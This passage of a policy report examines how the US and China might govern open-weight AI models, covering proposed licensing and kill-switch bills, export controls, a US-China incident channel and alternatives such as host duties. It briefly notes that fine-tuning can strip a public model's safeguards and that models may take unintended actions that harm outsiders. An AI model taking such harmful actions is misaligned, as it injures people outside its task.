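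The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Congress could override all three. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, contained duties for large developers that largely mirrored the state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace the states' versions of those duties. The draft would also have given CAISI a permanent legal basis for assessing models from the United States and its competitors.

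### From monitoring to proposed licences

The US government had considered restricting open weights two years earlier and decided to wait. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify limits. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and keep the option of restricting models later. The strongest open model at the time was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a week earlier.

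In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The administration thus accepted part of the futility argument, since controls on a closed model would end once an open model caught up with it. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

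CAISI now does some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended, but no law specifies which findings would lead to a restriction. Sharma reports that every limit Congress has enacted on Chinese models concerns what the government buys or uses. In December 2025, for example, the annual defence bill required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

According to Sharma, officials discussed further measures after Kimi K3 came out: trade restrictions on Moonshot AI, financial sanctions, and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that Congress was also working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

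Other proposals would let the government stop dangerous models:

- **July:** A House bill would let it shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- **September:** A Senate draft combined the power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
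- **December:** Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Of the three December bills, the MONITOR Act would require government approval to release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet federal standards. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

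These powers could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights if Congress applied them to open models, but they could not prevent a release in China or switch off downloaded copies. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. If this liability covered open models, developers would be liable for accidents on machines they could not see or control, which might discourage open releases even without a ban.

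SAFE's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would not begin for 18 months. If open models stay four months behind closed ones, any closed model released in the first 14 months after the law passed would have an open equivalent before those measures began.

The industry is still lobbying to keep open models available. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

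### Openness and control in China

The Chinese government has more influence over future open releases than the US government, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, has no doubt that it could stop companies from publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

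China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot there may need a security assessment and registration, but publishing model weights alone does not trigger these duties. Webster thinks Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic hacking or biological misuse, The Next Web reports.

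In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. For this reason, Webster disagrees with observers who took the remark about openness as an unconditional endorsement of open weights. The phrase dates from a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them.

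Open releases benefit China by spreading its technology abroad, bringing customers to Chinese cloud companies and pressing American rivals to lower their prices. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff. A company short of advanced chips may struggle to train its next model while serving millions of users, but if it publishes the weights of its current model, other people can supply the computers to run it.

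Some Chinese researchers have acknowledged the risks. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that further fine-tuning could compromise the protections of a public model such as R1. Z.ai has recognised the same problem in its work with Concordia AI on risk management. Foreign analysts expect the problem to influence Chinese policy. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) in July that China might find models with abilities like those of Mythos "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

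Sharma cites reports that Beijing may put export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models. Such controls could serve commercial and strategic aims as well as safety, since they would keep the best Chinese technology from foreign competitors.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban. Running a top model privately can require hardware worth millions of dollars, and anyone who used it to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a serious hacking threat to China's own interests would be more likely to cause a ban.

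When Webster published that analysis on 17 August, the strongest available open models were still well behind the American frontier in hacking. Developers have since released the weights of two more capable models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no public government order stopped either release. This is good evidence that any limit Beijing had was above the level of these models, but weaker evidence about the next generation, because a single attack on Chinese companies could change the government's view.

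### The September summit

Trump and Xi agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents when they met in Washington on 24 September, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. The summit left the two countries' technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

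These arrangements let the two countries talk but do not oblige either to test or hold back a model. An incident channel could still help with open weights. If attackers used a Chinese model against American hospitals, for example, the two governments could share technical details and warn other likely victims. That would limit the damage, but only after the model was public.

### What could still affect published weights

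People on both sides have proposed alternatives to rules for a few closed developers. Most of them would affect only future models.

| Alternative | Supporters include | Effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for every developer above a threshold | MacCarthy | None, unless the rules also bind hosts |
| International agreement | MacCarthy | None, unless countries agree to remove copies from public sites |
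| Duties on hosting and cloud companies | MacCarthy | Makes them harder to find and run |
| US investment in safer open models | Hedlin | Indirect, if users switch to a safer model |
| Spending on defence | Narayanan and Kapoor | Reduces the harm from any model, old or new |

If rules cover every developer, the models they reach depend heavily on the threshold. One based on computing is easy to state but misses improvements that need little of it, such as the later training that produced GLM-5.3. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wants mandatory rules based on what a model can do, including evaluation before deployment. A threshold based on capability would cover a model like GLM-5.3 if someone tested it properly before release.

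MacCarthy would ban any model that failed its tests, open or closed. He rejects the objection that only law-abiding companies would lose access, arguing that governments ban guns despite similar objections. He also argues that attackers need either a download site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company's servers, and that American law can reach both. His claim about download sites is doubtful, because criminals can share files privately, as people did with Meta's first LLaMA model. Sharma adds that a complete ban on downloads may be unlawful.

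Servers are a better target, since the largest models need hardware that few people own. Suppose 70% of attackers rent it from companies covered by the rules, and those companies detect half of them. The rules would then stop 35% of the attacks, at least until attackers moved to hosts in other countries. They would stop fewer as capable models shrank enough to run on home computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls on published models can work only at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but calls for more attention from policymakers to the companies that provide access to models.

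The organisations that run models can also prevent accidents. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and whether it works in an isolated environment. A hospital can restrict an agent's permissions and isolate it even if the model's weights were released years ago, but these controls don't address deliberate misuse.

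MacCarthy sees cooperation with China as the way to deal with companies beyond the reach of American law. He would require any model sold in the American market to pass US safety tests, and use that requirement as leverage in negotiations with China. The exemption for open models removes that leverage. An agreement between the two countries would cover most of the companies able to train a model as large as K3, but each government would have to trust the other's tests or find a way to check them.

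Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks an agreement with China would be easier if the United States had strong open models, since both countries would then be giving up something comparable. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Government agencies would also favour secure American open models where they suited the work. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes another response to China's lead, a legal safe harbour for open weights.

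The case for investment is strongest when the alternative is a ban. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push users abroad towards Chinese models. But Hedlin's plan depends on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and researchers do not yet know how to build them for large models. A criminal could also keep using an older, less safe model. The plan might even shorten the lag, because Hedlin wants closed developers to sell American open-weight companies the right to train on their models' answers. Those sales would need to exclude answers about hacking and dangerous biology.

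Stronger defences do not depend on recalling released weights. The June executive order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. These measures address the slow patching that Project Glasswing exposed. But the order provides no new money. It directs officials to look for funds in existing grant programmes, so Congress would have to fund a large expansion.
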